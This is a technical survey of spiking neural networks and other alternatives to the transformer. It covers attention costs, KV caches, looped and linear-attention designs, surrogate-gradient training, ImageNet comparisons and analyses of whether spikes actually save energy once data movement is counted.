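# Spiking neural networks and other alternatives to the transformer: what they offer, how they perform, and what a change of architecture would mean

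## What a transformer computes, what it costs, and what the alternatives change

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017. Nearly all leading AI models are based on it. The alternatives include spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses much as nerve cells do, and designs that differ less from the transformer. Most aim to save energy, memory or computation, so the case for each depends on what a transformer does and which part of that work uses the most of these resources.

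A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its *architecture* is the fixed plan that determines which operations apply to which data, and in what order. The *weights* are the numbers by which the network multiplies its data. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers that units in the network pass on, and they vary with the input. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one.

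### One token through the network

To process the last token of the text "The capital of France is", a transformer first looks it up in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. The length of the list is the model's width. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used lists of 512 numbers in its basic model, while large models now use several thousand. The original network also added a signal for the token's position, because attention by itself takes little account of word order.

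Next comes attention, the step by which tokens exchange information. Three weight matrices turn the token's list into three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query of "is", number by number, with the key of each token so far and adds up the products. A high total means a close match. A function called softmax then converts the totals into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is a mix of the values in those shares:

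$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here *t* is the position of the current token, *s* runs over all positions up to it, and *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values. The divisor, the square root of the number of entries in a key, keeps the totals from growing so large that training slows down. In the example, "capital" and "France" might receive large shares, and their values would then contribute heavily to the list for "is". This operation, called *full attention*, compares each token with every earlier token and takes a weighted mix of their values. The 2017 model ran eight such operations in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights.

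The feed-forward step processes each token separately. In the 2017 model, one matrix expands the token's list from 512 numbers to 2,048, the network sets every negative number to zero, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to 512. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts this step's share of a modern model's weights and operations at about two thirds. Attention and the feed-forward step each add their result to the token's list, and together they make up one layer.

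The original transformer was a translation system with two stacks of six layers each, one for reading the source sentence and one for writing the translation. Most language models today keep only the writing stack and make it much deeper. After the last layer, an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

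Training sets the weights that make "Paris" a likely next token. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) treats training as conceptually the same as fitting a curve to data points: one chooses a formula with adjustable parameters, defines a loss that measures how badly it fits, and adjusts the parameters until the loss is low. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. *Gradient descent* calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process over many batches of text. The method requires small changes in a weight to produce small changes in the loss, and all-or-nothing pulses violate this condition.

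### Where the cost lies

Nearly all of this work consists of one operation, the *multiply-accumulate*, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count it as two floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Passing a token through a matrix takes one multiply-accumulate per weight, so a model that uses ten billion weights for each token needs about ten billion multiply-accumulates per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter by Google DeepMind researchers in the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that training takes three times as many, because for each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, gradient descent needs two more of the same size in the backward pass. The usual rule is therefore two FLOPs per weight per token to run a model and six to train it.

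The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens. A text of *n* tokens has on the order of *n*² pairs, so doubling its length quadruples that part of the work. By the chapter's calculation, for a layer of typical proportions, the ratio of attention's pairwise work to all the other matrix work is the text's length divided by eight times the model's width. With a width of about 8,000, the pairwise work exceeds the rest only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. It is therefore a tiny share of the computation for a short question, but can be most of it for a large body of program code.

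Transformers replaced recurrent networks as the standard for text because they can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, even though the computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so it can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it. A transformer in training already has the whole text and can predict every next token at once, using a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues note that an attention layer needs a constant number of sequential steps whatever the length of the text, while a recurrent layer needs *n* steps for a text of *n* tokens.

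That suited graphics processors (GPUs), chips with thousands of arithmetic units that work side by side. Large matrix multiplications also suit GPUs because multiplying two square matrices of side *N* takes on the order of *N*³ operations on only *N*² numbers, so the larger the matrices, the more arithmetic the chip can do for each number it fetches. Chip makers have since built special circuits for matrix multiplication. According to figures in *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an operation outside these circuits on NVIDIA's A100 GPU uses about eighteen times the energy of one inside them. An alternative can therefore need fewer operations than a transformer and still use more energy on such a chip, if its operations run outside the matrix circuits.

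A trained model loses most of the parallelism of training when it generates text. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In the first, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, much as in training, and arithmetic usually limits its speed. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory limits its speed because the chip must fetch the weights again for each new token and uses each weight only once.

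For every new token, the chip must also read the keys and values of earlier tokens. These do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them in the *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. The cache holds one set of keys and values per layer for every token so far, so it grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a long text, it can take up about as much memory as the weights.

Moving this data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Karfakis and colleagues use figures of 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per matrix operation on the A100, or 1.4 per multiply-accumulate, and 104.88 picojoules per byte read from the chip's main memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so fetching it takes about as much energy as 150 multiply-accumulates. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the newer H100 that imply a ratio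 of about 180. Both papers use the same component measurements, by Antepara and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The ratio describes the worst case, in which the chip fetches a weight for only one token. A server that writes answers for many users at once can fetch a weight once and apply it to all of them. On the A100 figures, the fetch and the arithmetic take equal time at about 150 simultaneous texts. Patel and Singh point out that the KV cache can't be shared this way, because each text has its own. Hardware has not been closing the gap either. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, rose 17-fold.

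### What the alternatives change

A *standard transformer* has ordinary numerical activations, uses full attention in every layer, has a fixed number of layers, and generates text one token at a time. Each alternative lacks at least one of these properties.

*Spiking neural networks* change the form of the activations. Each unit adds up its input over time and sends a one-bit pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Because the weight is multiplied by either one or zero, the chip can add it or skip it without using a multiplier. Whether this saves energy depends on how rarely the units fire and how much data the chip still has to move.

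*Linear attention* changes how tokens exchange information. Instead of keeping a growing store of keys and values, the network merges each new token into a fixed-size memory, so total computation grows in proportion to sequence length rather than its square. State-space models, a related family, also carry a fixed-size state. But a fixed-size memory cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry.

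A *looped transformer* sends its hidden state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka's example in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* is the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. The model stores the weights of 22 layers but does the arithmetic of 44, and its KV cache is as large as that of a 44-layer network. Looping therefore adds depth and computation without adding weights to store, which is a different tradeoff from that of linear attention.

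The remaining designs change how the model produces its output, or what it predicts. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and refines the draft over several rounds. Ma and Patterson observe that diffusion raises the demand for arithmetic but not for memory, and chip makers can supply arithmetic more easily. An energy-based model scores candidate answers and searches for one that scores well ("energy" here is a mathematical term unrelated to electricity). A joint-embedding model predicts an internal summary of the missing part of its input rather than the exact words or pixels.

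Few of these designs discard the transformer entirely, so "non-transformer" is a matter of degree. In a separate survey of models that mix full attention with layers that need less computation, Raschka notes that Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps full attention in every fourth layer. A diffusion model for text usually has transformer layers inside it. Even SpikingBrain2.0, which changes both the activations and the attention, began as a transformer. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (*SpikingBrain2.0*, 2026) converted it from the existing model Qwen3-4B with about 4,700 GPU-hours of further training. Its good scores are evidence that a trained transformer can be converted and still perform well, but much weaker evidence that a spiking network could have learned the same things from scratch.

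The transformer has also changed since 2017. Patel and Singh describe how developers let groups of attention heads share keys and values, and how the Chinese lab DeepSeek compressed both into a smaller list, which cut the KV cache roughly tenfold. An alternative that beats the original design may be no better than the transformers companies now run.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these designs varies greatly in strength. The easiest kind to produce is an *operation count*, which needs only the architecture and some algebra. Counts are exact about what they include, but they leave out data movement, and the choice of what to include can decide the result. For example, Vartziotis and colleagues count six operations per weight per token for running a model, three times as many as How To Scale Your Model, which derives two for running and six for training. This difference comes from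 the counting alone, not from hardware.

A *simulation* adds a model of the chip. Pan and colleagues report that, in a simulated circuit running at 500 MHz, spikes cut power by 46.5 per cent compared with the same kind of network using 8-bit whole numbers. That baseline is demanding, which makes the result more convincing. But the figure is reliable only to the extent that the simulation captures the power a finished chip would use for memory and communication.

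*Measurement on a chip* includes resource use that a count or a simulation may miss, provided someone measures the right quantity. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs whose times were within ten per cent of each other but whose energy use per GPU differed by up to 6.6 times, so a faster design does not necessarily use less energy. Measurements also tend to cover whole systems. The developers of Ling 2.5, a model that uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers, report about 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2, another trillion-weight model. Raschka cautions that this compares two complete implementations and does not isolate the effect of the attention mechanism.

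To isolate the effect of a mechanism, researchers need *matched training runs*, in which two models differ only in that mechanism and are trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. In practice the match is often partial. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai trained a looped and an unlooped model with 30 billion weights each. The looped model scored 30.42 on the mathematics test AIME25, compared with 19.17 for the unlooped model. However, the looped model used about ten per cent more computation in training, and it also uses more for every token it writes. The extra training seems too small to explain the whole gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much looping would help if both models used the same amount of computation.

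The last kind of evidence is *use in a leading model*. Z.ai put loops into its flagship, GLM-5.4, in November 2026, and the American company Thinking Machines released a looped model for laptops the same month (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Such adoption is good evidence that a technique works at full scale, which small experiments can't establish, but poor evidence of how much the technique contributes, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data and training too. Z.ai gave no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself when it announced the model. Press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops had no official confirmation in September 2026. Raschka thought the reports were probably true but still attributed the model's success mainly to better training methods and data.

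## How spiking neurons compute and how networks of them are trained

A unit in a spiking neural network (SNN) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as an ordinary unit does, but over several *time steps*. At each step it either sends a spike or sends nothing. Between steps it stores one number, the *membrane potential*, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The usual unit is the *integrate-and-fire neuron*, a simple model that Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, traces back to 1907.

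### From input to spikes

At every step the neuron adds its weighted input to the potential and compares the total with a threshold. If the total reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and the potential drops. Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training*, describe these operations with equations equivalent to

$$u_t = \beta\, h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad h_t = u_t - \theta\, s_t$$

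Here *x* is the weighted input, *u* the potential before firing, θ the threshold, *s* the output and *h* the potential that remains for the next step. When the input consists of spikes, *x* is the sum of the weights on the connections where a spike has just arrived. The factor β is the fraction of the potential that carries over from one step to the next. It equals 1 in the plain integrate-and-fire neuron and lies between 0 and 1 in the *leaky integrate-and-fire neuron*. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, derive the leaky version from the equation for a circuit in which charge drains from a capacitor through a resistor.

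Suppose the threshold is 1, there is no leak, and the input is 0.3 at every step. The potential climbs to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then reaches 1.2 at the fourth step. The neuron fires, and subtracting the threshold leaves 0.2. It fires again at the seventh step, when the potential is 1.1, and at the tenth, when it is exactly 1. Three spikes in ten steps is a rate of 0.3, the same as the input.

Some models reset the potential to zero after a spike instead of subtracting the threshold. In the example, this would discard the excess of 0.2, and the neuron would fire only twice, at steps four and eight. Fono and colleagues note that researchers prefer subtraction for this reason. A constant negative input never produces a spike. The firing rate of an integrate-and-fire neuron therefore follows the same rule as a feed-forward unit that sets negative numbers to zero, except that the rate cannot exceed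 one spike per step.

A leak makes the timing of the inputs matter. With β = 0.5, a constant input of 0.3 never lifts the potential above 0.6, so the neuron never fires. Two inputs of 0.7 in successive steps make it fire, because half of the first remains when the second arrives and the total is 1.05. If an empty step separates them, the total is 0.875 and the neuron doesn't fire.

### Rates and firing times

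In *rate coding*, the value that a neuron passes on is its *spike rate*, the share of time steps in which it fires. Its precision depends on the number of steps, *T*. With four steps instead of ten, the neuron in the first example fires once, so the value is 0.25 instead of 0.3. An input of 0.49 also produces one spike in four steps, so it also gives 0.25.

A neuron can fire from 0 to *T* times in *T* time steps, so rate coding distinguishes *T* + 1 levels. A number stored in *b* bits has 2<sup>*b*</sup> levels, so matching it takes 2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1 steps, which is 15 for four bits and 255 for eight. Many spiking networks for images run for four steps, which gives each activation five levels, or a little more than two bits.

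The fair baseline for such a network is therefore a *quantised network*, an ordinary network that stores its activations or weights in a few bits. Yao and colleagues prove that a layer of integrate-and-fire neurons can compute exactly the same result as a layer with whole-number activations. In their proof, each neuron has a threshold of 1, resets by subtraction, receives all its input at the first step and runs for *D* steps. The number of spikes then equals the input rounded down to a whole number and limited to the range 0 to *D*.

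Other codes need fewer steps. One kind sends a value as a binary number, one digit per step, so that a spike counts for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on. Eight steps then give 256 levels, and 0.3 becomes about 0.297. Chen, Song and Sun (2026), in *LAS*, use a code of this kind and point out that the number of steps it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the number of levels. Because spikes no longer all count the same, the receiving neuron has to scale each one according to its step.

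*Time-to-first-spike coding* represents a value by the time of a single spike, and an earlier spike usually means a larger value. In the example without a leak, an input of 0.6 causes a first spike at step two and an input of 0.3 at step four. Each neuron spikes at most once, so activity is sparse. But *T* steps still allow only *T* possible firing times, plus the case where the neuron doesn't spike, so this code reduces the number of spikes but not the number of steps. Fono and colleagues add that it is sensitive to noise, since a small shift in time changes the value.

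Evidence from biology also led researchers to take firing times seriously. Maass cites experiments in which people classified images within 100 milliseconds, although the signal had to pass through at least ten stages of neurons. In monkeys, a single visual area finished its processing in 20 to 30 milliseconds. These neurons usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so estimating the firing rate of just one would take about as long as the area's entire computation.

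### What theory proves about spiking neurons

Maass asked how many ordinary units it takes to do the work of one spiking neuron. His first example is the task of detecting whether two lists of *n* bits both have a 1 in the same place. A single spiking neuron can do this if each pair of corresponding inputs has its own delay, so that pulses from different pairs never overlap, and the neuron's threshold lies above the height of one pulse but below that of two. A network of simple threshold units needs at least *n*/log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1) units, or 101 for lists of 1,000 bits.

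Maass's stronger result concerns detecting whether any two of *n* numbers are equal. If each number determines when an input neuron fires, equal numbers produce pulses that arrive together, and a single spiking neuron can respond to the coincidence. In an ordinary network with smooth (sigmoidal) units, the number of hidden units needed grows in proportion to *n*. Real nerve cells probably need more than two pulses to fire, so he also analysed a version that requires two groups of three simultaneous pulses. In that version, an ordinary network would need at least 1,663 hidden units to match one spiking neuron with 10,000 connections.

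These proofs cover particular tasks, chosen because detecting coincidences helps to solve them. They do not show that a spiking network needs fewer units to recognise a face or continue a sentence. Spiking neurons can also do worse than threshold units. If their pulses are rectangular, as is common in electronic versions, no network of them, however large, can decide whether one real number is the sum of two others, a task that three threshold units can do. Pulses that rise and fall gradually remove this limitation. *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons* (Maass, 1997) showed that with such pulses even noisy spiking neurons can approximate any continuous function of several variables, as ordinary networks can.

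The results also assume that someone has already found the right delays. *On the Complexity of Learning for a Spiking Neuron* (Maass and Schmitt, 1997) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the delays makes a single neuron produce the desired output for every input in a given list. This holds even when each delay can only be 0 or 1 and all the weights are fixed. NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *On the Nonlearnability of a Single Spiking Neuron* (Šíma and Sgall, 2005) extends the result to delays of any length. Adjustable delays also increase the amount of data needed. The VC-dimension, which measures how many different functions a unit can represent and hence how many examples it needs, grows as *n* log *n* for a spiking neuron with *n* delays, compared with *n* + 1 for a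 threshold unit.

These worst-case results don't rule out success in practice. Training an ordinary network is generally NP-hard too, as Fono and colleagues point out, but gradient descent still works well. A more practical limit on the theory is that the most common trained SNNs use none of the features Maass's proofs depend on. They run in a few discrete time steps, carry information in spike counts, and have no adjustable delays. With a single time step, such a network is mathematically the same as a network of threshold units, the older type that Maass showed to be weaker.

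### Surrogate gradients

Gradient descent does not work directly on all-or-nothing spikes. If a neuron's potential is 0.9 and the threshold is 1, a slightly larger weight might raise the potential to 0.91, but the neuron still does not spike and the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, even if a larger weight change would reduce the loss. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains that the derivative of the firing step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is not well defined.

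The standard remedy is a *surrogate gradient*. When the network processes an input, its neurons fire in the usual all-or-nothing way. When the training program works backwards from the loss to the weights, it replaces the derivative of the firing step with that of a smoother curve. *Temporal Flexibility in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a triangle:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{h^2}\max\left(0,\; h - |\theta - u|\right)$$

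The constant *h* sets the width of the triangle. With *h* = 1 and a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.9 gives a surrogate gradient of 0.9, a potential of 0.2 gives 0.2, and a potential of 2.5 gives zero. Neurons with potentials just below or just above the threshold therefore receive the largest corrections. Researchers also use several other curves. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites evidence that the choice of curve makes little difference to the outcome.

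The method works, but the program follows the slope of a function that the network doesn't compute. *Joint A-SNN* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting error is sometimes hard to estimate and makes training slower and less stable than for ordinary networks. Gradients can also fade as they pass back through many layers, because any neuron whose potential is far from the threshold blocks them. According to *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian and colleagues, 2021), a surrogate gradient lets corrections reach the layers before a silent neuron but cannot change the weights on that neuron's outgoing connections, because no spike passed through them to affect the result.

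Training also takes a lot of memory. The potential at each step depends on the potential at the step before, so the program has to work backwards through time as well as through the layers, and store the state of every neuron at every step. Memory use grows with the number of layers multiplied by *T*. Yao and colleagues cite a spiking version of ResNet-19, a 19-layer image network, that needed about 20 times as much memory as the ordinary version when trained with ten steps. Longer spike trains make activations more precise but also make a large model harder to train.

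Yao and colleagues avoid much of this burden by training the network in a single step, with whole-number activations from 0 to *D* in place of spikes. When the finished network runs, each whole number is replaced by that many spikes. On a network with 10 million weights, this method raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to 77.8 per cent, from 71.3 per cent with conventional training over four steps. Together with a better architecture, it cut training time on eight A100 GPUs from 63 hours to 12. The neurons also fired less often, averaging 0.39 spikes each per image instead of 0.96. This integer-valued training is still in use, for instance in *Parallel Time-Aligned Spiking Self-Attention for Consistent Integer-Valued Training and Spike-Driven Inference* (2026).

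If each neuron fires at most once and time is continuous, the gradient can be calculated exactly, because when a neuron spikes changes smoothly with the weights. The program can therefore calculate how much earlier a larger weight would make the neuron spike. Fono and colleagues describe a classifier of this type in which the output neuron that fires first gives the answer. The calculation requires sorting the spikes and solving a special equation for each neuron, which can be slow on ordinary computers.

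### Conversion from an ordinary network

*Conversion* avoids the gradient problem by training an ordinary network first. The developer then copies its weights into a network of the same shape that has an integrate-and-fire neuron in place of each unit. Each neuron's spike rate approximates the original unit's activation. Conversion takes little extra computation, and it lets developers turn existing large models into SNNs. However, Guo and colleagues say that a converted network only mimics the original and learns no features of its own.

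The approximation is good only if *T* is large. Every neuron rounds its value to one of *T* + 1 levels, and the errors pass on to later layers. The network also has to run for enough steps for the rates to settle before it can give an answer. Among the converted networks that Yao and colleagues list, one took 1,024 steps to reach 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and an early object detector took 3,500 steps. Newer methods need far fewer steps. A network called Fast-SNN reached 73.0 per cent in seven steps, although it has 138 million weights.

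Large language models add the problem of outliers, activations far larger than the rest. Suppose that most activations in a layer lie below 2 but a few reach 100. If 15 steps have to cover the whole range, each step spans almost 7, and nearly all the ordinary values round to zero. If the range stops at 2 instead, the network loses the outliers, which strongly affect its performance. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the language model OPT-7B and addressed it by using two spiking units with different thresholds, one for ordinary values and one for outliers.

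Transformers also contain operations that have no simple spiking equivalent. An integrate-and-fire neuron can add up inputs and cut off negative values. But softmax needs exponentials and a division, and layer normalisation rescales a token's numbers according to how widely they vary. Many converted transformers still do these operations in ordinary arithmetic, so they are only partly spiking. Converting a whole language model requires further approximations for these operations.

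Some methods combine conversion with direct training. Guo and colleagues train an ordinary and a spiking network side by side. The two share some of their weights, and the spiking network learns to match the ordinary one's outputs at several depths. With four time steps, a spiking ResNet-18 trained this way reached 77.39 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

### Local learning rules

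*Local learning rules* change each connection using only information available there. They don't send exact gradients backwards through stored copies of past activity, and brains probably don't either. The best-known local rule is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP). In its usual form, a connection grows stronger if its input spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after, so inputs that help trigger a neuron gain influence over it. STDP needs no labels and no backward pass, which makes it attractive for chips that learn while they operate.

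Guo and colleagues write that spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is limited to small datasets, and suggest that this is because it lacks global information about the error. It adjusts a connection in an early layer according to how close together two neurons fired, without information about whether this made the network's final answer better or worse. Fono and colleagues find that the best results on conventional hardware come from methods adapted from ordinary networks, but leave open whether this will hold on chips built for spikes. For now, the large spiking networks that perform well rely on gradient descent, so their resemblance to the brain is limited to how they run.

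### Results on images

Researchers have compared spiking and ordinary networks most often on image recognition. The cleanest comparison comes from *Spikformer* (2022), which introduced a transformer that uses spikes for queries, keys and values and has no softmax. A version with 9.32 million weights scored 95.19 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 77.86 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 96.73 and 81.02 per cent. Switching to spikes therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on CIFAR-100.

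ImageNet is a larger test, with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Spikformer reached 74.8 per cent accuracy on it, and later spiking transformers have passed 80 per cent. Yao and colleagues compare their E-SpikeFormer with well-known ordinary networks. All figures below are for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Time steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
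| E-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 19 | 4 | 79.8 |
| DeiT-S | Ordinary | 22 | – | 79.8 |
| Swin-T | Ordinary | 29 | – | 81.3 |
| E-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 52 | 4 | 80.6 |
| CAFormer-M36 | Ordinary | 56 | – | 85.2 |
| E-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 83 | 8 | 84.0 |
| DeiT-B | Ordinary | 86 | – | 81.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary | 89 | – | 83.8 |
| E-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 173 | 8 | 85.1 |

Spiking networks can match some good ordinary networks of similar size, but not the best one in the table, CAFormer-M36, which scores slightly higher than a spiking network with three times as many weights. The comparison also controls for size but not for training. Yao and colleagues pre-trained their networks on partly hidden images to make the design work at larger sizes. They also used distillation, in which a network learns to copy another's outputs. When they trained with binary spikes instead of whole numbers,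 accuracy fell as the network grew, even with the pre-training.

Small differences in accuracy between spiking networks deserve little weight, because published figures for the same network vary. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports 77.64 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for Spikingformer, a successor to Spikformer, while *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports 75.85 per cent.

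E-SpikeFormer's scores are also weak evidence for the merits of spikes themselves. Its training produces a quantised network with five or nine activation levels, and the spiking version is designed to reproduce those activations. The quantised network would be just as accurate without spikes, so the case for converting its whole-number activations into pulses depends on what the pulses save when the network runs.

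Spikes should have a more natural advantage with event cameras, which record changes in brightness as they happen instead of taking full frames. Yao and colleagues tested their design on HAR-DVS, a collection of event-camera recordings of 300 kinds of human activity. The design scored 49.2 per cent with 18.7 million weights, while SlowFast, a non-spiking video network, scored 46.5 per cent with 33.6 million. TimeSformer, the best non-spiking network in their comparison, scored 50.8 per cent with 121 million.

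## When spikes save energy and when they do not

The case for spiking networks usually starts from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and whose nerve cells communicate by spikes. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz attributes the brain's efficiency to spending energy only where it is needed and to keeping memory and processing together in its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. In *To Spike or Not To Spike*, Ottati, Gao and colleagues (2023) contrast the brain's 20 watts with the training of ViT-G/14, a large image network, which they estimate took 159 megawatt-hours. A brain would take about 900 years to use that much energy.

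In a spiking network, the savings should come from replacing multiplications with additions and from skipping silent units altogether.

### The common estimate

Many papers estimate these savings by counting operations. They assume that each multiply-accumulate in an ordinary network uses 4.6 picojoules and each addition in a spiking network uses 0.9 picojoules. These figures come from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz and apply to 32-bit numbers on 45-nanometre chips. Papers still use them, including *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* and *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026).

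Suppose a network runs for four time steps with a spike rate of 0.1. Each connection then carries 0.4 spikes per input on average, and the additions use 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 picojoules. A connection in an ordinary network uses 4.6 picojoules, nearly 13 times as much. A factor of about 5 comes from the lower energy per operation, and a factor of 2.5 from the rarity of spikes.

By this method, a spiking network that runs for five time steps or fewer uses less energy than a conventional network, however often its neurons fire. Even if every neuron fired at all five steps, the additions would use 4.5 picojoules per connection, compared with 4.6 for the conventional network.

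The comparison also depends on the choice of a 32-bit baseline. Ottati and colleagues list 0.20 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and 0.03 for an 8-bit addition, also at 45 nanometres. An ordinary network with 8-bit numbers therefore needs 0.23 picojoules per connection, less than the 0.36 for the 32-bit spiking network in the example. With 8-bit weights the spiking network would need 0.012, so it still uses less energy for arithmetic. But at this precision arithmetic is a small part of the total, because reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory takes 10 picojoules, or 1.25 per byte.

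### Counting the movement of data

*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents an energy model that includes these costs. It pairs each spiking network with a quantised "twin" that has the same structure and weight precision. A rate-coded neuron distinguishes *T* + 1 levels over *T* time steps, so the twin's activations have *b* = log<sub>2</sub>(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up. This gives two bits for three time steps, three bits for four to seven, and four bits for eight to fifteen.

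The model describes a chip with many small cores, each of which keeps its weights in its own memory and exchanges activations with the others over a network. Leaving out some small terms, the energy per connection is

$$E_{\text{spiking}} = T s\,(e_{\text{add}} + e_{\text{event}} + e_{\text{weight}}), \qquad E_{\text{twin}} = d\, e_{\text{mac}} + b\, e_{\text{bit}} + e_{\text{weight}}$$

Here *s* is the spike rate and *d* is the share of the twin's activations that are not zero. The other symbols are the energy used by an addition, sending a spike, fetching a weight, a multiply-accumulate and sending one bit of ordinary data. The full model also counts the energy the spiking network uses to read and store each neuron's membrane potential at every step, but this matters little when a neuron has thousands of inputs.

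Sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3.0 picojoules in the model, while sending one bit of dense data takes 0.25. Dense data arrive in a fixed order, so the receiver can tell from a number's position which unit sent it. A spike can come from any neuron at any step, so it must carry an address and be routed separately. In the model, each network uses whichever method takes less energy.

In the example with four steps and a spike rate of 0.1, moving the spikes takes 4 × 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2 picojoules per connection. The non-spiking twin sends three bits, which takes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 picojoules. The additions take about 0.02 picojoules on the newer 22-nanometre process assumed in the model, so the saving on arithmetic is far too small to make up the difference.

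The spiking network uses less energy to fetch weights because it fetches a weight only when a spike arrives, on average 0.4 times per connection, while its twin fetches every weight once. The two networks use the same total energy if each fetch takes 0.75 picojoules. *Matterhorn* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all four people who built the energy model, gives 0.098 picojoules per bit, so fetching a 4-bit weight takes 0.39 picojoules and an 8-bit weight 0.79. With 4-bit weights, the spiking network uses more energy in total than its twin, 1.36 picojoules compared with 1.14. With 8-bit weights, it uses slightly less, 1.52 compared with 1.54. The results of the 2024 paper imply a lower fetch energy, at which the twin uses less in total at both precisions.

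The spiking network's advantage in weight fetches also shrinks when a chip uses each fetched weight more than once. Yan, Bai and colleagues calculate how far activations can travel before the non-spiking twin uses less energy, again for four time steps and a spike rate of 0.1. Without any weight reuse, the limit is an average of 0.46 hops between cores. The limit rises to 0.67 hops if the spiking network keeps its fetched weights for all four steps. It falls to about 0.05 hops if both networks process 64 inputs together and share each fetched weight among them.

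### Break-even spike rates

Going from two-bit to four-bit precision doubles the data the twin has to send, but it raises the number of steps a rate-coded spiking network needs from three to 15. The more steps the spiking network takes, the less often its neurons can fire at each step if it is to use no more energy than the twin. The break-even rates below are for neurons with 4,096 inputs and a twin in which 80 per cent of activations are zero.

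| Time steps | Weight precision | Break-even spike rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 29.7% |
| 2 | 8 bits | 12.3% |
| 2 | 4 bits | 10.4% |
| 3 | 8 bits | 8.2% |
| 5 | 4 bits | 5.7% |

The rows use different weight precisions, but the two results for two steps suggest that precision has only a modest effect. The one-step figure is a special case because both networks send one bit per activation, and at such a high spike rate both send it as dense data, so the comparison depends only on arithmetic. A rate of 5.7 per cent over five steps means fewer than 0.3 spikes per neuron for each input. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a threshold of 6.4 per cent, which comes from an earlier version of the same analysis.

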